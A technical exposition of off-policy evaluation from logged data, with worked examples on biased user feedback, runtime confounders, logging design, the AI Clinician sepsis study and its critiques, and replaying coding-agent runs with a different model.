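Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. They group conversations by topic, estimate quality and response rates within each topic, and weight the topics by how often they occur. They tested this method on public data with simulated feedback, using a language model's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Versions of their model with weak assumptions about response rates were wrong by 22 to 33 points, and a version with informative assumptions was wrong by 4 to 13.

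Those assumptions cannot come from the log, because each topic has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users) but only two observed counts. The 16 approvals and 20 complaints fit 80% good answers with response rates of 2% and 10% as well as they fit 50% good answers with rates of 3.2% and 4%. The counts therefore don't show how much more likely a dissatisfied user is to respond, although Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get the necessary information from the feedback channel.

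Zhao and colleagues designed their sensitivity analysis for missing responses as well as for treatments. In the example, Γ would have to be about 3 for the range to include the true share of good answers, and the range would then be 16% to 80%. Asking a random sample of users for a rating gives a much narrower range. If 80% of them reply and 78% of the replies are positive, the true share is between 62% and 82%, apart from sampling error, whatever the others would have answered.

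### Factors in the log that the policy may not use

Sometimes the log does record the confounder, but the deployed system can't use it. A company may hold survey data on some users that its router can't access, or the law may forbid decisions based on a protected characteristic. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, call such factors *runtime confounders*. Analysts often delete them from the log, since the policy can't use them, but this biases the estimate. Kim and colleagues keep them in the propensity and leave them out of the policy only, so each row's weight is

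$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x,u)}$$

where u is the runtime confounder. If the opening log recorded which group each user belongs to, a rating of A would get a weight of 1.25 from a generous user and 5 from any other. The estimated value of moving everyone to A would then average 0.70. Deleting the group would make every weight 2 and bring back the estimate of 0.76. With the group in the propensities, the usual interval for a fixed policy is valid again.

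The company can also estimate how much approval it loses by lacking information about its users. Suppose instead that half of the users approve of 80% of A's answers and 60% of B's, and the other half approve of 60% of A's and 80% of B's. A router that uses each user's group achieves an approval rate of 0.80, and a router without that information achieves 0.70. Kim and colleagues learn both kinds of policy on one part of the log and compare them on the rest. Their interval for the difference in value fails if the two policies are almost identical, as when the apnoea trial's learned policy was compared with operating on everyone. They also suggest acquiring the information whenever its estimated benefit exceeds its cost, but this rule ignores the uncertainty that their interval measures.

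### Designing the log for later evaluation

An organisation that controls the model menu can avoid much of this analysis by assigning models at random in a small share of conversations and recording the propensities. A confidence interval of ±0.01 for the difference between two models with approval near 70% requires about 32,000 randomised users with one rating each, or more conversations if users return.

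Where overriding users' choices would annoy them, the organisation can randomise which model the menu selects by default. Comparing average ratings between users given different defaults then gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of changing the default, just as the JTPA lottery gives the effect of offering training. Whether to change the default is often the decision the organisation faces. The effect of the model itself is harder to estimate, because the default changes only some users' choices. Jin, Xu and colleagues point out that such data usually identify the average effect only for those users, and that nobody can tell in advance who they are.

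*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design in which two models answer every prompt and the system shows the user one answer at random, so each propensity is exactly one half. The user rates that answer and doesn't have to compare two long texts. The log keeps the features of both answers, so a later replay doesn't have to reconstruct the one that wasn't shown.

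With more than two options, the organisation has to decide how often to try each. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) proves that equal probabilities minimise the worst-case error of IPW when nothing is known about the options or the policies to be evaluated. If both are known, the best probability for each option is proportional to the new policy's probability times the square root of the option's success rate. Suppose the new policy would use two models equally often, and their success rates are 64% and 16%. The best logging probabilities are then two thirds and one third. The variance is 17% lower than if the organisation logged with the new policy itself, and the success rate while logging is 48% instead of 40%.

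The benefit is much greater with thousands of options. In a simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a policy that picks among the ten best. A log of 1,000 rows that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 rows with equal probabilities, because under equal probabilities only one row in 1,000 contains an item the policy might pick. But an organisation that doesn't yet know which policies it will consider should keep every propensity above a set minimum, as the Jordanian experiment did.

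## Logs of multi-step agents and of intensive care

Picking a model from a menu is one decision with one outcome. But a doctor in intensive care adjusts a patient's drugs many times, and a coding agent (a language model that works by running commands on a computer) may take fifty steps to fix one bug. Each choice changes the situation for the next one. The log has one *record* per patient or run. Each record contains a *state* (the information available when the choice was made), an action and ideally a propensity for every step, and often a single outcome at the end.

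To estimate the value of a new policy π, the analyst multiplies the ratios of the two policies' probabilities over all the steps of a record:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{p(a_{it}\mid s_{it})},\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose every record has ten steps and the logging policy took the new policy's action half the time at each step. About one record in 1,024 follows the new policy throughout, so a log of 10,000 records contains about ten of them. If six of those succeed, the estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 15 points.

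The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is ten. If one of the ten records had nine times the weight of each of the others, it would be 3.6.

The bootstrap has to resample whole records, just as it resamples whole users from a usage log. Copying a record's outcome onto each of its ten steps and resampling the steps would make the interval too narrow by a factor of 3.2. Even the correct bootstrap fails when few records match the policy. If all ten matching patients survived, every resample gives 100% survival and the interval has zero width, although a policy with a 74% survival rate would produce ten survivors out of ten in 5% of such logs.

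A record's weight changes only at decisions where the new policy's probabilities differ from the logging policy's. If the new policy changed only the first of the ten decisions, about 5,000 records would be usable, each with a weight of 2.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but they disagree about doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a dosing policy from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, sorted patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables, and allowed five doses of each treatment, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 for survival and −100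 for death, discounted by 1% per step.

They built 500 candidate policies, each from a different random 80% of the admissions. For each candidate, they computed a 95% lower bound by bootstrapping its weighted estimate on the remaining 20%, then chose the candidate with the highest bound. This resembles selection by simultaneous lower bounds, but it omits the larger critical value needed to account for choosing among many candidates. For 500 unrelated policies, that value would be 3.7 standard errors instead of 1.645. The 500 policies came from overlapping sets of patients, so the correct value is below 3.7.

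The search did not inflate the main result, because that result came from 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The median bootstrap value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. If these records averaged 14 steps, as the Boston ones did, a policy under which everyone survived would score about 88. On that assumption, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to 18% of patients dying, close to the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Even without discounting, 84.5 would correspond to 8%. It would be extraordinary for better dosing of two treatments to reduce deaths that much.

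The doctors' propensities were also estimated, and the estimates depended on how the program sorted patients into states. When the researchers kept one AI policy fixed and re-estimated the propensities with 500 different sortings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time. Resampling patients within a single sorting leaves out this uncertainty.

### Which patients the estimate counts

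Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had warned about such estimates five months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They learned a similar policy from the same Boston database and found that, of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

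The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time. Softening the policy adds little information. In the ten-step example, it raises the effective sample size from 10 to 12 if the softened policy follows the logging policy's other choices the remaining 1% of the time.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original article's 500 models, giving no fluids or vasopressors to any patient appeared better than what the doctors did, a result that made little medical sense.

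In an invented example, half of the patients are mildly ill and 10% of them die, while 40% of the severely ill half die. Doctors treat every severe case and half of the mild ones. The only records that match the policy "never treat" are therefore mild cases, so its estimated mortality is 10%, compared with 25% in the log. Every bootstrap resample also lacks untreated severe cases. The weights average 0.5 over the whole log when they should average 1, but this sign of the problem disappears when they are divided by their sum.

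In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for "never treat" covers only the healthiest patients, so nobody should compare it with the others. They argued that the AI policy does not share this bias, since it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

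The reply shows that the AI Clinician does not simply avoid treatment, but it does not show that the patients with large weights resemble the rest. At a 5% agreement rate, only one record in 8,000 would follow the policy for three steps. The developers accepted that their estimator and its bootstrap interval may be biased, and that the system needed prospective testing before clinical use.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the record may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor. The program could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

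Hidden confounding is a further problem, because doctors see things that the 48 variables leave out. Sorting patients into states can also hide a confounder that the log recorded. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the sorting with 100 states and different random starting points, the learned policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. Small errors in the propensities also multiply. If each propensity is 10% too low, a 14-step weight is 4.4 times too large. Sensitivity bounds therefore widen quickly with the number of steps. However, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) derives bounds for sequential decisions that hold under any confounding.

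Doctors may also stop treatment because they recognise that a patient is dying. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with such data in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*. The original study tried to exclude these cases by removing patients who had stopped receiving vasopressors and died within a day of the end of data collection. But patients who came off vasopressors and survived stayed in the data, which makes stopping look safer than it was.

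### Later sepsis studies

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value tends to favor policies that few records support. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, studied 18,377 intensive care stays with a mortality of 5.9%, scoring survival as 100 and death as 0. Among their candidate policies, estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. With ten effective records, the chance of seeing no deaths is 54% even if the policy has no effect on mortality.

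Sun and Tang therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing policies. Shorter steps made this minimum harder to meet, because they give a policy more chances to differ from the doctors. The largest effective sample size was about 80 with one-hour steps and over 350 with eight-hour steps. On test data, 29 of the 32 bootstrap intervals for the chosen policies' weighted estimates included the doctors' value of 94.09.

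Prospective work on the AI Clinician has not yet shown whether it helps patients. In a first study, off-duty clinicians reviewed its suggestions for batches of patient data. Veeva's trial listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a plan to run it at the bedside in four British intensive care units. The registry entry of the same name (2023) gives a target of 64 participants, a completion date of June 2023 and the status "unknown". Another experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to study how the suggestions affect prescriptions. None of these is a randomised comparison of patient outcomes. A June 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, calls for prospective evaluation before anyone deploys such systems.

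### Smoothing inside the Bellman equation

An organisation may want to know how much any policy could achieve before it trains a new one. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning*, construct an interval for the highest average reward per step that any policy could earn in the long run. They start from the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of an action to the value of the choices that follow:

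$$J+Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+E\Bigl[\max_b Q(S',b)\,\Big|\,s,a\Bigr]$$

J is the best average reward, R is the expected immediate reward, and S′ is the next state. Q is the relative value of taking an action now and making the best choices afterwards.

For a single decision, softmax smoothing replaces one maximum with a weighted average. A multi-step problem has a maximum at every future step, so a tie in one state also affects the estimates for the states that lead to it. If an analyst solved the equation for Q and then smoothed the result, Q would give the value of always choosing the best action later on, which the smoothed policy does not do. Lu and colleagues put the softmax average inside the equation before solving it, so Q gives the value of the smoothed policy.

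They then average the following score over all steps, using cross-fitted estimates of J, Q and λ:

$$J_\beta+\lambda(s,a)\bigl\{r-J_\beta+\mathrm{sm}^\beta(Q_\beta(s',\cdot))-Q_\beta(s,a)\bigr\}$$

For large β, the weight λ is approximately how many times as often a state and action would occur under the best policy as in the log. It replaces the product of ratios because the method can combine steps from different records. In the ten-step example, about 50,000 of the 100,000 steps match the new policy, and the method can use all of them.

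The term in braces has mean zero given everything earlier in the record, so the errors form a martingale, as in next-row scoring. With N records of H steps, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√(NH), where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the scores. The proof allows ties and a logging policy that changes over time on a fixed schedule. It assumes independent records, so it does not cover a logging algorithm that learned from earlier records.

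The smoothing bias shrinks in proportion to exp(−βΓ), where Γ is the smallest non-zero gap between the best action and another in any state. β must grow faster than log(NH) but more slowly than √(NH), where NH is the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, with a million steps and a gap of 0.1, β must exceed about 92 to keep the bias below a tenth of the standard error. With a gap of 0.01 it must exceed 921, close to the upper limit of 1,000, so near-ties between actions can still make the interval unreliable.

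Lu and colleagues simulated a process with 100 states and 100 actions, five of them tied for best in every state. Coverage of their intervals stayed near the nominal level under one constant and two changing logging policies. Coverage was persistently too low when they estimated a single best policy and then applied a doubly robust correction. A method that multiplied the ratios sometimes gave intervals orders of magnitude wider. The logs were very large, typically 4,000 records of up to thousands of steps, and the researchers used the simulated process itself to set β.

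They also applied the method to ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which a language model calls software tools to complete a user's request. GPT-4o attempted each of 37 tasks eight times, which gave a log of 296 runs and 1,047 steps. They clustered the standard errors by task because attempts at the same task are related. For one-step tasks, the estimates were close to a reference value of 0.9825. For longer tasks, the reference value was 0.4386 and the 95% intervals were wider.

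This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The reference is the best value in a model fitted to the same log, so the winner's curse can inflate it. The theory also requires every state-action pair to have a positive probability in the log, and the log has only 1,047 steps for 1,080 pairs (30 states times 36 actions).

The theory also requires finite sets of states and actions, and each state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. In ToolSandbox, the state records only the type of task, the progress so far and whether the agent has already called a tool, so two very different conversations can count as the same state. Every policy must be able to reach every state eventually. This rules out states such as death, and it is doubtful that an agent that keeps calling the wrong tool meets the requirement.

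### Replaying an agent's run with another model

A company can save money by switching between a large and a small model during an agent's run. Developers often evaluate a switch from logs by inserting the other model's recorded output and assuming that the rest of the run would have stayed the same. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this assumption with about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

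Gonuguntla let each original run finish, then chose fork points at 30% and 70% of its length. At each point, Gonuguntla rebuilt the computer's state by repeating the earlier commands, then let the same model continue in one copy and the other model in a second. The same-model runs show how much would have changed without a switch. A replayed step counts as valid if all the commands since the fork match the original run. The last column gives the extra difference in commands that the switch caused, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks.

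| Switch | Fork | Valid steps, other model | Valid steps, same model | Extra difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% | 0.25 (0.19 to 0.32) |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.74) |
| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.53) |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed from the original at the first command. Switching did not cause all of this mismatch, because the small model often did not reproduce its own run, although its settings should have made it nearly deterministic.

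Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each switch from the new model's own complete run on the same bug. The predictions were right in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. They were wrong for all three successes after a switch, and two predicted successes did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases. The three successes came from only two bugs, so the experiment shows much more clearly that runs diverge than how often replay would choose the wrong model.

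Importance weights are impractical for such long runs, because even if two models agreed on 90% of commands, only 0.5% of fifty-step runs would match throughout. A model that always picks its most probable output also leaves no overlap, because every propensity is 0 or 1.

However, a company that only wants to know whether to switch at a given point can randomise that one decision and let each run finish. The propensity is then one half, regardless of how many steps follow. With success rates near 50%, about 1,500 runs on separate tasks would give an interval of 5 percentage points either side of the estimated difference.
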